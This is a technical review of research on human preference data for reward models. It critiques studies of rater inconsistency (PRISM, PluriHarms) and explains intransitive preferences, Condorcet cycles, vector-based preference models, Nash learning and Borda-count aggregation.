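Ghafouri and colleagues searched two existing datasets for cases in which the same person had rated similar material. In PRISM, participants wrote messages to chatbots and rated the answers from 1 to 100. In PluriHarms, raters judged users' requests instead of chatbots' answers.

*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) describes the second dataset. A language model wrote 11 versions of each of 5,692 requests, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful. The researchers kept 150 of these, mostly from the middle of the range, and 100 Americans rated all 150 in random order. A rating of 0 meant that a helpful answer would do no harm, and 100 meant the greatest potential harm.

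Ghafouri and colleagues counted a pair of similar prompts as inconsistent if one person's ratings were at least 15 points apart.

| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs compared | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Median rater's share of inconsistent pairs | 56.4% | 36.7% |
| Average gap in points | 23.7 | 16.3 |

Neither column is good evidence for Ghafouri and colleagues' conclusion that inconsistency is routine for the typical rater. For PRISM, an appendix reports 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold, 54.9% of them inconsistent, and doesn't explain why the numbers are so different. That is about 31 pairs per person, far more than people would produce by sending nearly the same message twice. Most of these pairs are therefore probably different answers to a single message, which a rater should score differently when one is good and the other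 is bad. The median of 56.4% is so close to 54.9% that it probably comes from this larger pool.

The PluriHarms figure has a similar flaw. The 673 pairs come from only seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged one prompt more harmful than the other in four of those seven. In about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases, the rater gave the more harmful prompt a clearly higher rating. Their more detailed analysis correctly counts those ratings as consistent.

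### The 44 identical answers

Ghafouri and colleagues also looked at 44 cases from PRISM in which someone gave different scores to the same answer, from the same model, to the same message. They sorted the cases by likely cause.

| Classification | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A friendly reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
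| Measurement artifact, such as not reading the answer | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's message | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63 and 85 |

These cases cannot show how common inconsistency is, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected them for being inconsistent. They started with the 136 pairs whose scores were at least 15 points apart, which excluded everyone who gave identical answers similar scores, and then kept the pairs with identical answers. They acknowledge that the cases do not show how often consistent raters lack an opinion.

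They treat the cases as tests of stability over time, but most of the duplicates probably appeared on the screen together. After the first turn of a PRISM conversation, the chosen model wrote two replies to each message, and sometimes the two were identical. Kirk and colleagues report that the same person rates duplicates when a prompt receives two or three identical answers. They also found that one person's scores for identical answers varied less than different people's scores did, which suggests that the ratings reflect something lasting about the rater.

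A rater who sees two identical replies side by side may give them different slider scores just to pick one. Four of the nine published PRISM examples include a score of exactly 50, which could be a deliberate rating or a slider left in the middle.

The classification depends heavily on the researchers' own judgement. They classified a case as a non-attitude partly because they could not imagine anyone having a preference about that kind of content. All 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges ended up in that category, a result that Ghafouri and colleagues present as support for their scheme but that largely follows from their method. The two ratings of the Kanye West reply fit a constructed preference well, since the reply could seem balanced at one moment and evasive at another, but a careless second rating could also explain them.

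### Rewording a harmful request

The best evidence on wording comes from the three pairs of PluriHarms prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues judged to be equivalent.

| Subject of the two prompts | Average ratings | Raters more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

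One person rated one version of the reactor request 100 and the other 0. Across the three pairs, a person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time.

Wording probably affected the ratings of the reactor prompts, because the average differed by 15 points between the two versions. The higher-rated version mentioned ignoring alarms, while the other mentioned suppressing automatic shutdown mechanisms. A reader might still see a real difference in meaning, since one was a request for a rapid increase in reactivity and the other for maximum power. The two app prompts had almost the same average rating, so the large gaps in individual raters' scores went in both directions. Those gaps could reflect slips, weak opinions or different views about which wording sounded worse.

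PluriHarms did not repeat any prompts word for word, so nobody knows how many raters would have changed their ratings by 30 points if the wording had stayed the same. Raters also judged 150 prompts in random order, and some may have grown tired or less easily shocked between seeing one version of a prompt and the other.

Ghafouri and colleagues ran a follow-up survey with 15 people and two reworded pairs. They report an average shift of 17.7 points, but also that only two participants (about 13%) moved by 15 points or more. These results are hard to reconcile, so the survey adds little evidence.

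### Removing inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues' best-known result is that removing the most inconsistent raters from PluriHarms reverses the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts and shifts average ratings by 13.2 points. A verdict here means that most raters put a prompt above or below 50. They measured inconsistency in three steps:

1. Three language models sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and the researchers kept only the labels on which all three agreed.
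2. For each rater and theme with at least five prompts, they calculated the variance of that person's ratings.
3. They divided this by the variance expected in a random set of the same person's ratings. A ratio below 1 means that the rater scored prompts on that theme more similarly than prompts in general.

The ratio measures how much a rater's scores vary within a theme, not whether the rater contradicts themselves. PluriHarms deliberately includes prompts with different levels of harm. A rater who gives a question about preventing self-harm a 10 and a request for methods a 95 will have a higher variance on that theme than a rater who gives both a 95. The rater who distinguished between the two prompts therefore counts as less consistent, despite never having given the same prompt two different scores.

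The top of the scale adds to the problem by limiting how much high ratings can vary. Ratings that average 90 can have a standard deviation of at most 30, while ratings that average 50 can have one as high as 50. Someone who rates every prompt on a theme as very harmful therefore cannot have large gaps between their ratings. Dividing by the rater's overall variance corrects for people who give high ratings to everything, but not for people who give low ratings to harmless subjects and high ratings to every sensitive one.

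Ghafouri and colleagues found a strong negative correlation (−0.65) between the ratio and the average harm rating, and concluded that inconsistent raters are more permissive. At least part of that link probably comes from the way they calculated the ratio. In their statistical model, differences between themes accounted for more than four times as much variation in the ratio as differences between raters, so the ratio depends more on the prompts in each theme than on the rater's reliability.

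The headline figures also overstate the effect of removing raters. According to the appendix, using only the more consistent half of the raters changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. The published 18.6% seems to come from adding the two, since 28 out of 150 is 18.7%. The 13.2 points is the gap between the two halves, and removing one half would move the overall average by only about half as much (6.6 points).

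Some verdicts would change even if the researchers removed raters at random. If the share of raters who called a prompt harmful were spread evenly from 0% to 100% across the prompts, dropping a random half of the 100 raters would reverse about six of the 150 verdicts. PluriHarms concentrates on borderline prompts, so random removal may reverse more than that. Ghafouri and colleagues don't report how many verdicts it would reverse. They say that nobody yet knows whether removing or down-weighting these raters would improve a reward model.

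### Inattention and better noise models

A simpler explanation for many of these results is that raters weren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and do well on clear cases, and that they vary with wording and content. This reply is partly convincing, especially for the reactor prompts, where the average changed. But passing an occasional check doesn't show that someone read all 150 prompts carefully, and the link with content relies partly on the researchers' own classification.

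Another objection is that statisticians can already handle unreliable raters, for example with a reliability number for each person or an extra term for difficult items. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models exist, and that a rater who picks A in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference worth learning. They reply that a developer cannot use a single noise term to decide whether to discard an answer, rewrite the question or keep a weak preference. This is a good argument, and it does not depend on the disputed figures. They also argue that ordinary noise models would miss the lean towards permissive ratings, which is less convincing because the evidence for that lean is the flawed ratio.

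PluriHarms contains evidence that raters are not mostly answering at random. Li and colleagues showed 100 of a person's ratings to GPT-4.1 and asked it to predict the other 50. Its average error was 19.6 points, compared with 25.4 when it saw the group's average ratings instead. Some of the improvement may come from learning how strict a person is or how they use the scale, but random answers would not have helped the model.

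Researchers would learn more about rater consistency by planning repeats than by searching more old datasets. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. They recommend 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which is enough to estimate reliability across a large dataset but not to judge individual raters. If a rater's true retest agreement is 68%, an estimate from 20 repeats has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. At 50 cents a judgement, repeating 5% of 10,000 judgements would add $250 to a budget of $5,000.

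### Fatigue and working conditions

Asking a rater the same question twice will not reveal a change in judgement if the rater is equally tired or distressed both times. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that prolonged strain may lead raters to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. Raters who share an employer, a schedule and a stream of disturbing material might shift in the same direction. They would then agree with each other, so the usual quality checks would miss the shift.

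Even a small shift in raters' judgements could matter. If strained raters made 20% of the judgements, and strain made them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer, an even split would become 53% to 47%. Both values are illustrative, as nobody has measured them. The reward model would then score the comforting answer 0.12 points higher. With the same weak penalty as in the earlier examples (a β of 0.1), RLHF would raise the chance of the comforting answer from 50% to 77%.

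Most evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, not from choosing between chatbot answers. To look for an effect in preference data, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose checking whether a rater's choices drift with time on task, or as the share of distressing prompts in their recent work rises. The analysis would have to account for changes in topic, instructions and models. It requires timestamps and, ideally, a record of who made each choice, but companies rarely publish these.

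Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk report no results, so their hypothesis is untested. They also plan a pilot study, which outsiders could run, that would compare three versions of the open model Tulu 3 from successive stages of training on 200 prompts. The pilot would check whether their measures of comforting language are reliable. It could not show that tired or distressed raters caused any difference between the versions, partly because GPT-4o, not human raters, judged the new answers used in Tulu 3's preference training. A direct test would have the same people judge the same pairs when rested and when under strain. It would need ethical review if the material could distress them.

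## Intransitive preferences: choosing A over B, B over C and C over A

Preferences are intransitive when someone picks answer A over B, B over C, and C over A. This loop is called a cycle. A rater who makes the same three choices every time has 100% retest agreement, but no reward model can fit those choices, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. Cycles also appear when raters make mistakes, or when a developer pools the choices of people whose individual preferences are transitive. The number of cycles in a dataset therefore means little until an analyst separates these causes.

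### Transitivity when choices vary

Preferences are transitive if anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Real raters sometimes change their choices, so researchers need a version of this rule for probabilities. Write P(A,B) for the probability that a rater picks A over B. There are two common versions:

- Weak stochastic transitivity: if P(A,B) and P(B,C) are both at least 50%, then P(A,C) is also at least 50%.
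- Strong stochastic transitivity: under the same condition, P(A,C) is at least as high as the larger of the other two.

Suppose people prefer A to B 70% of the time and B to C 80% of the time. Weak transitivity requires them to prefer A to C at least 50% of the time, and strong transitivity requires at least 80%. The Bradley-Terry model is stricter still, because adding the two score gaps gives a single predicted value, about 90%. If the true figure is 60%, the majority choices contain no cycle, but the Bradley-Terry model is still wrong.

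Singh and Davidov (2024), in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, explain such cases by splitting comparisons into a ranking part and a cyclic part. In the ranking part, A might beat B by 1 point, B beat C by 1, and A beat C by 2. In the cyclic part, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 1. When the two parts are added, A beats B by 2, B beats C by 2, and A still beats C by 1, so there is no cycle. A cycle appears only if the cyclic part is large enough. In this example, if it were three times as large, C would beat A by 1.

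### The money pump

Economists and philosophers usually regard cyclic preferences as irrational, and their best-known argument is the money pump. Imagine someone with the preferences above owns C. They prefer B, so they pay a cent to swap C for B. They pay another cent to swap B for A, and a third to swap A for C. They now own C again, have lost three cents, and have the same reasons to repeat the trades.

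The main reply, which the philosopher Frederic Schick made in 1986, is that someone who notices the pattern of trades has a good reason to refuse the next offer, even if they would accept it on its own. Defenders of the argument have since designed sequences of trades that exploit even people who look ahead, but these rely on further assumptions about how people plan.

The argument has limited force against raters. A rater doesn't own the answers, pays nothing to switch, and may judge the three pairs hours apart with no chance to notice the loop. The loop is a problem for the developer instead, because the choices don't identify a best answer.

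### Tversky's gambles

The most famous evidence that individuals have cyclic preferences comes from a 1969 study by the psychologist Amos Tversky. He used five gambles in which the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00 as the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24. Tversky expected some people to ignore small differences in the chance of winning and choose the bigger prize, but to choose the likelier win when the difference was large.

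Someone who ignores differences in probability of up to 2/24 would choose a 7/24 chance of $5.00 over an 8/24 chance of $4.75, and the 8/24 chance of $4.75 over a 10/24 chance of $4.25. But they would choose the 10/24 chance of $4.25 over the 7/24 chance of $5.00, which completes a cycle.

According to *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024), Tversky tested 18 students and kept the eight whose first choices suggested intransitive preferences. Those eight then judged each of the ten pairs 20 times over five weekly sessions. Tversky concluded that five of them violated weak stochastic transitivity. Because he selected the students this way, the study could show that cycles exist but not how common they are.

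In 1985, Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne found an error in Tversky's statistical test. When they corrected it, only one of the eight students clearly violated transitivity. According to Ranyard and colleagues, more accurate methods developed since then find three.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that someone can violate weak stochastic transitivity without ever having a cyclic preference. Their example is an academic adviser who meets a student at an alumni centre (A), a library (B) or a coffee shop (C), and always chooses the nearest. From nearest to farthest, the order is ABC from Monday's classroom, BCA from Wednesday's and CAB from Friday's. Over the term, the adviser picks A over B, B over C, and C over A two-thirds of the time each, even though the adviser's preferences are transitive on every day.

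Regenwetter and colleagues therefore use a different test, called the triangle inequality:

P(A,B) + P(B,C) − P(A,C) ≤ 1

If someone prefers A to B 90% of the time and B to C 90% of the time, they must hold both preferences at once at least 80% of the time. If their preferences are transitive at every moment, they must therefore choose A over C at least 80% of the time. Someone with the same 90% rates who chooses A over C only 70% of the time breaks this rule but still satisfies weak stochastic transitivity.

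By this test, transitive preferences fitted the data of at least six of Tversky's eight participants. Regenwetter and colleagues also looked at more than 20 other studies of people and animals and found violations about as often as a 5% significance test would produce by chance. They concluded there was no unambiguous evidence of intransitive preferences.

Researchers disagree about whether Tversky's finding replicates. Ranyard and colleagues list several studies that reproduced it, while *Risky decision making*, a paper on the same kind of gamble, lists several that did not. Ranyard and colleagues also report a 2014 analysis that compared transitive models with an unrestricted one. It found strong evidence against the triangle inequality for three of Tversky's eight participants. Similar analyses of four replications found such evidence for about a quarter of participants.

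The evidence now suggests that a minority of people have real cycles in their preferences when choosing between gambles designed to produce them. These results don't show that raters have such cycles when comparing chatbot answers, which differ in far more ways than a prize and a probability.

### Three ways to produce a cycle

The simplest cause is error. Suppose a rater ranks three answers ABC and picks the wrong one in each comparison with probability e. There are two ways to produce a cycle:

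- The rater gets A against B and B against C right, but wrongly picks C over A. The probability is (1 − e)² × e.
- The rater gets A against B and B against C wrong, but correctly picks A over C. The probability is e² × (1 − e).

These add up to e(1 − e). With an error rate of 20%, the rate suggested by the ten-person retest described earlier, 16% of triples contain a cycle. A rater who guesses every time produces cycles in 25% of triples, only nine percentage points more than this fairly careful rater.

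Aggregation can produce a cycle even if nobody makes a mistake. Suppose three raters rank the answers as follows:

| Rater | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is called a Condorcet cycle, and it has the same structure as the adviser's choices, with three people in place of three days. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these choices gives all three answers the same score, so it predicts an even split on every pair, although the raters split two to one on each.

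The third cause is a change of criteria. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (Amidei, 2020) gives the example of someone who judges two pairs of sentences by their grammar and the third by its fluency. A rule like the one Tversky proposed can have the same effect. Suppose three answers to a medical question contain 7, 8 and 9 correct facts, and the fewer facts an answer has, the friendlier it is. A rater who overlooks a difference of one fact picks the friendlier answer in the two close pairs, but prefers the answer with 9 facts to the one with 7. The rule is sensible, and a rater who keeps following it will produce the same cycle every time.

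The table shows how to tell these causes apart when one person judges all three pairs and then judges them again. It assumes that the raters in the last two rows make no mistakes.

| Cause | First time | Second time |
|---|---|---|
| 20% error around a fixed ranking | A cycle in 16% of triples | A cycle in 16% of triples, seldom the same ones |
| Aggregation of different people's rankings | No cycle for any individual | No cycle for any individual |
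| A rule that shifts between criteria | A cycle | The same cycle |

Amidei suggests checking raters by looking for cycles, which, unlike repeating questions, needs only one round of judgements. But the check works only if the criterion is narrow and fixed. With a broad instruction such as "choose the better answer", a cycle may show only that the rater noticed different things in different pairs. The check is also weak when raters must pick a winner, because six of the eight possible patterns of choices among three items are transitive. If ties are allowed, only 13 of 27 patterns are transitive, so a guesser is easier to spot.

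### Testing cycles against error

To tell whether error alone explains the cycles in a dataset, an analyst needs to know how often raters err. In the simple model above, a rater who judges the same pair twice contradicts themselves with probability 2e(1 − e), which is double the rate of cycles. If retest agreement is 68%, raters contradict themselves 32% of the time, so error alone should produce cycles in about 16% of triples.

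This rule assumes that every pair is equally hard. But the same 68% could come from raters who guess on 64% of pairs and never make a mistake on the rest. If those guesses are scattered across the triples, 22% of triples will contain a cycle. A cycle rate of 20% would therefore not show that anyone had intransitive preferences.

Checking whether cycles run mostly in one direction can also mislead, because random errors produce both directions equally often only under some error patterns. If the true ranking is A, B, C and each comparison has a 20% chance of error, the cycle "A over B, B over C, C over A" appears in 12.8% of triples and its reverse in 3.2%. Under Bradley-Terry errors, which are rarer when the scores are far apart, the two directions are equally common.

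A better test has three steps:

1. Each rater judges all three pairs at least twice, with other items in between.
2. The analyst estimates the error rate for each pair from how often raters contradict themselves.
3. A program simulates raters with transitive preferences and those error rates thousands of times, and counts how often they produce as many cycles as the real data.

Cycles that recur when a rater judges the same triple again are the most informative, because a rater with a fixed ranking and a 20% error rate would produce the same cycle both times in under 2% of triples. The simulation should also include raters who switch between rankings, like the adviser, since they can produce more cycles than raters with a fixed ranking.

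Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) ran a related test on seven AI models in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They had each model compare pairs of items from sets of 50, such as jokes, cities by population, or characters in dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit. For each triple, they measured how far the choices fell short of strong stochastic transitivity, then compared the average with simulations of a single ranking plus random error. The models fell further short than the simulations in nearly all cases, even with the wording and order of the options fixed.

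This rules out a single ranking with independent errors, but it doesn't rule out transitive preferences. A mixture of several rankings usually predicted the models' other choices better than a single ranking did. Chawla and colleagues also fitted such a mixture to pooled human choices from the Moral Machine, a large online survey of similar car dilemmas. A ranking that favors saving children and pregnant women accounted for 59% of the mixture, one that favors saving doctors and executives for 26%, and a third for 15%. Pooled choices can't show whether different people hold these rankings or the same people switch between them.

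### Graduate students and AI judges

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, looked for inconsistency in human comparisons of chatbot answers. They built SAGE, a test for AI models that act as judges, and gave part of it to 20 graduate students. The students compared six answers to each of 50 questions, two at a time. The answers came from six models of very different ability in the easy set and from a single model in the hard set.

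Each question had six answers, which make 15 pairs. The researchers collected a judgement of each pair in both orders, or 30 judgements per question. They calculated the share of pairs with conflicting judgements and the smallest number of judgements they would have to change to get a consistent ranking.

| | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with conflicting judgements in the two orders | 14.5% | 33.2% |
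| Changes needed for a consistent ranking, out of 30 | 2.24 | 6.52 |
| Changes needed just to resolve the conflicting pairs | at least 2.18 | at least 4.98 |

Feng and colleagues conclude that even qualified people struggle to keep their preferences consistent and transitive. The study can't support that conclusion, because the researchers deliberately showed the two orders of each pair to different students. If one student likes detail and another likes brevity, they will disagree about many pairs without either being inconsistent.

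The number of changes is also not a count of cycles, because every conflicting pair requires at least one change, whatever happens in the other pairs. The last row of the table gives the share of conflicting pairs multiplied by 15, which accounts for almost all the changes in the easy set and about three-quarters in the hard set. The remaining 1.54 changes in the hard set could come from Condorcet cycles among the students, individual mistakes, or inconsistent ties.

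For the AI judges, the same model judged both orders of each pair, so any conflict was an inconsistency within that model. On the hard set, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave conflicting judgements on 25.0% of pairs and GPT-5-Chat on 43.6%. Comparing these figures with the students' 33.2% would be misleading, because the students' figure also includes disagreement between people.

Most of the AI judges' inconsistency also came from the order of the answers rather than from cycles. GPT-5-Chat's judgements on the hard set needed an average of 6.70 changes to become consistent, and at least 6.54 of those were due to conflicts between the two orders.

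Feng and colleagues found some evidence that AI judges shift their criteria. When a judge first wrote a list of criteria for the question and then used it for every pair, conflicts fell by 16.1% and the number of changes by 11.0%. Nobody tried this with the students. It would be a useful experiment, because written criteria should reduce cycles caused by shifting standards but have little effect on those caused by careless clicks.

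### When majority preferences fit a reward function

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that scores can rank the majority's choice higher in every pair if and only if the majority preferences contain no Condorcet cycle. They assume that no pair is tied.

Scores cannot represent a cycle because, as noted earlier, A would have to score higher than itself. The rest of the proof shows how to assign scores when there are no cycles. Moving repeatedly from any answer to one that beats it must end at an answer that nothing beats. That answer gets the highest score, and repeating the process with the remaining answers gives the other scores in descending order. An analyst looking for cycles needs to check only groups of three answers, because any longer cycle contains a cycle of three.

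The theorem only requires the scores to give the right order, not to match the percentages. It also doesn't guarantee that Bradley-Terry training will find such scores when they exist.

Liu, Long and colleagues also argue that cycles are almost certain, so reward models cannot fully represent human preferences. This claim is much weaker than the theorem because it depends on a particular model of raters. In this model, each rater independently produces a strict ranking by drawing a favourite at random, then a second choice from the remaining answers, and so on, with each answer's chances set by its weight. With at least three raters and weights that stay within fixed limits, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of answers grows.

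In this model, the probability that a rater ranks A above B is A's weight divided by the sum of the two weights, which is the Bradley-Terry formula with each score equal to the logarithm of the weight. So if the weights differ, a large enough population of these raters has no Condorcet cycles, and a reward model could represent its average preferences perfectly. The cycles arise because a small panel may not reflect the population. A developer could remove them by asking more people about each pair, but that would not remove cycles caused by real groups that rank the answers ABC, BCA and CAB.

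As the number of answers grows within a fixed range of quality, more pairs are nearly equal, and a panel of three raters splits almost at random on those pairs. Most preference datasets, however, have only a few answers per prompt. When Liu, Long and colleagues simulated random mixes of the six possible rankings of three answers, only about 6% produced a cycle. If three raters each rank three answers at random, their majority preferences form a cycle in 12 of the 216 possible cases, or 5.6%.

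Real preferences may also have more structure than independent draws. Suppose raters differ only in how formal they like an answer to be, and each prefers whichever answer is closer to their own ideal. The economist Duncan Black showed in the 1940s that majority preferences contain no cycles in such cases. Cycles become possible when raters disagree about several things at once, such as formality, length and religion.

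The probability that some cycle exists is a poor measure of the harm to a reward model. A set of 100 answers contains 161,700 groups of three, and a cycle in just one of those groups makes a perfect fit impossible. If that cycle is among the worst answers, it would make almost no difference to the chatbot trained with the reward model.

### Treating cycles as errors

A developer who thinks most cycles are mistakes can clean the data and keep the ordinary reward model. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, took cleaning further than most. They collected 40 million comparisons, had people check a small part using search engines and other tools, and had AI judges label more with those checked examples as a guide. In the largest stage, they kept comparisons that an earlier reward model predicted with confidence and sent uncertain ones for further checks. They then trained eight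 Bradley-Terry models on the 26 million comparisons that remained.

The results support cleaning the data. One version with 8 billion parameters averaged 79.3 across seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for an earlier open model with 70 billion parameters. By contrast, among variants of an older reward model, those with a modified training formula did worse on average than the original.

The procedure would tend to remove cycles, even though it examines comparisons one at a time. A balanced cycle leaves all three scores nearly equal, so the reward model's prediction for each pair is uncertain, and an AI judge may then relabel one of the pairs. Relabelling improves the data if the cycle came from labelling mistakes, but it overrules one of the groups if the cycle came from three groups with different rankings. Benchmarks whose questions mostly have an agreed correct answer would not show that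 a group's preference had been lost.

### Representing cycles with vectors

Another option is to replace the single score with a representation that allows circular preferences. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a General Preference Model, which gives each answer a vector, a list of numbers that can be drawn as an arrow. In the simplest version, all the arrows have the same length and point outward from the centre of a clock face. The advantage of one answer over another is the sine of the angle from the first arrow to the second, measured anticlockwise.

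If A is at 0 degrees, B at 120 and C at 240, each step from A to B, B to C and C back to A is a turn of 120 degrees, whose sine is 0.87. The model multiplies this sine by a number it learns from the prompt, then uses the same curve as Bradley-Terry to convert the result into a probability. If that number is 0.8, each step of the cycle has a probability of two-thirds, as in the example with three raters. The full model uses several pairs of numbers for each answer and, with enough pairs, can represent any pattern of preferences.

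Some other models can represent cycles by reading both answers together, but they need a separate calculation for every pair. For 100 answers, that means 4,950 calculations, compared with 100 for the General Preference Model.

In tests on four sets of cycles, the General Preference Model predicted every choice correctly, while a Bradley-Terry model got between 50.0% and 62.9% right. The researchers constructed these cycles from UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI ratings. One cycle runs through honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. The result therefore shows that the model can learn cycles, but it isn't evidence that human raters produce them. The Bradley-Terry model's low accuracy is also partly unavoidable, because any ranking can get at most two of the three choices in a cycle right.

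On RewardBench, an ordinary test of reward models, the General Preference Model scored 91.9% and a Bradley-Terry model scored 90.6% when both used the same 8-billion-parameter base model. The gain was larger with a smaller base model, but representing each answer with several numbers instead of one may help for reasons unrelated to cycles.

The effect on chatbots is less clear. An AI judge compared answers from chatbots trained for three rounds with the smaller reward models against a reference model's answers. It preferred the chatbot's answers 45.6% of the time when the chatbot was trained with the General Preference Model and 42.1% with Bradley-Terry. Adjusting for answer length put Bradley-Terry ahead, 40.0% to 36.1%. All four such comparisons after the third round reversed this way, so longer answers may explain the General Preference Model's apparent advantage.

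Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, also found that the clock face cannot represent a fourth answer that is better than A, B and C when those three form a cycle. An answer on the clock face beats only those less than half a turn ahead of it. A, B and C are spread evenly around the circle, so no position puts all three within that half turn. Adding dimensions helps, but Huang and colleagues prove that for any fixed number of dimensions, there is some cycle for which the model cannot represent an answer that beats every member.

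They address this by adding an ordinary score to the vectors, much like Singh and Davidov's division into a ranking part and a cyclic part. The fourth answer can then have a high score while the vectors represent the cycle among the others. They report a modest gain of 1.23% on RewardBench 2 with a small Gemma model.

### Seeking a mix that no rival beats

Even if a model predicts a cycle accurately, the chatbot has no best answer to give. Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced Nash learning from human feedback, which treats the problem as a game. As Liu, Long and colleagues describe it, a neural network estimates how often people would prefer one answer to another, and two language models then compete to write the answers people prefer. The aim is a Nash equilibrium, a strategy that no rival can beat more than half the time.

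With the three raters above, a chatbot that always answers A loses to a rival that always answers C in two-thirds of comparisons. A chatbot that picks one of the three answers at random, each a third of the time, can't lose on average. Against C, for example, it draws when it also answers C, wins two-thirds of the time with B and one-third with A, which averages 50%. Choosing between answers at random is called a mixed strategy.

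The proportions may not match what people want. Suppose 40% of raters rank the answers ABC, 20% rank them BCA and 40% rank them CAB. Then 80% prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. The table compares the raters' first choices with the answers a chatbot would give after each kind of training. The RLHF figures assume that all three answers were equally likely before training and use the same weak penalty as the earlier examples (β = 0.1). The Nash learning figures assume no penalty.

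| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters' first choice | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| RLHF with a Bradley-Terry reward model | 93% | less than 1% | 6% |
| Nash learning | 20% | 20% | 60% |

RLHF produces A nearly every time, although 60% of raters prefer C to A. Nash learning produces a mix of answers that depends on how many raters prefer each answer to each of the others. It gives C more often than A, even though equal numbers of raters rank A and C first.

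Liu, Long and colleagues present Nash learning as a way to preserve minority preferences, but it preserves them only when no answer beats every other. They prove that when one does, the equilibrium is to give that answer every time. In one of their examples, an answer beats its three rivals with 53%, 52% and 51% of the vote. The chatbot would always give that answer, even though nearly half the raters in each comparison preferred the other one.

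They also show that an overall winner becomes rare as the number of answers grows. With three raters, the probability that one exists falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of answers. This result has the same weakness as the claim about cycles because both use the same model of independent rankings. With unequal weights and enough raters, the answer with the highest weight would win every comparison, and Nash learning would choose it every time.

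A random mix of answers doesn't match people with the answers they prefer, even when the Condorcet cycle is real. If three equal groups each have a different favourite, a chatbot that picks each answer a third of the time will give each person their favourite only a third of the time. If the cycle came from mistakes in judgement instead, one answer is the best, and the chatbot would give a worse one two-thirds of the time.

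## How one reward model combines people who disagree

A reward model can misrepresent raters even when their preferences contain no cycles, because a choice between two answers shows which one a rater preferred but not by how much. Suppose answer A benefits 60% of raters by 1 unit each, on some common scale, and does nothing for the rest. Answer B benefits only the other 40%, by 5 units each. If every rater chooses the answer that benefits them more, 60% of the choices are for A, and the Bradley-Terry model scores A higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. But the average benefit is 0.6 units for A and 2 units for B. The choices and scores would be the same whether B benefited each rater in the minority by 0.1 units or by 500.

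RLHF can then train a chatbot to give the majority's preferred answer all or nearly all of the time. If both answers were equally likely before training, a chatbot trained with the weak penalty from earlier examples (β = 0.1) gives A 98% of the time. With no penalty, it always gives A. Raheja and Pochhi call this last outcome "preference collapse".

### Why some mistakes are useful

A developer would learn more from raters who sometimes made mistakes than from raters who never did, provided the mistakes were rarer when more was at stake. Suppose each rater chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula, where an option's score is how much that rater benefits from it. The majority would pick A 73% of the time and the minority would pick B 99% of the time. B would then win 56% of all comparisons, and the reward model would score it 0.24 higher than A.

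That puts the answers in the right order, but the gap is much smaller than the true difference of 1.4 units. Raising the minority's benefit from 5 units to 50 would increase the gap only to 0.25, because people who already choose B 99% of the time can hardly choose it more often. *The Sign Estimator* likewise finds that standard training can give weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

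One remedy is to ask raters how much better the chosen answer is. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes earlier work that used such ratings either to require a larger score gap for stronger preferences or to give those preferences more weight in training. Both methods rely on raters meaning the same thing by "much better", which is doubtful given how differently people use rating scales.

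### A reward model as a Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is or which instructions they received. They prove that a Bradley-Terry model trained without this information ranks answers by their Borda count. This measure, taken from an old voting rule, is the percentage of raters who prefer an answer to another answer, averaged over all the other answers. The proof assumes unlimited data, equal numbers of comparisons for every pair, and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

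To see how this works, add a third answer to the example. The 60% rank the answers ABC, and the 40% rank them BCA.

| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

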